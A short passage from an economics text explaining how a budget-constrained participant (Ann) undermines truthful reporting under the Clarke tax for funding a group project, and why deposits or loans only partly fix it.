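A person may also value the project at more than they can pay now. Suppose Ann would get benefits worth 180 over several years but has only 130 in cash. After paying her share of 100, she has only 30 left for her tax of 50.

If the group excuses her from paying the remaining 20, truthful reporting is no longer always the best strategy. Someone in her position with a net value of 35 could claim 50, pay 30 and come out 5 ahead. The group would then build a project with a total net value of −15.

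The group could instead ask everyone to deposit their share plus the size of their reported net value. This deposit is always enough, because nobody's Clarke tax exceeds the size of their own report. But Ann could then report no more than 30, so the reports would total −20 and the group would reject a project worth 30 more than it costs. A loan would let her report her full 80, if the lender could make her repay it.
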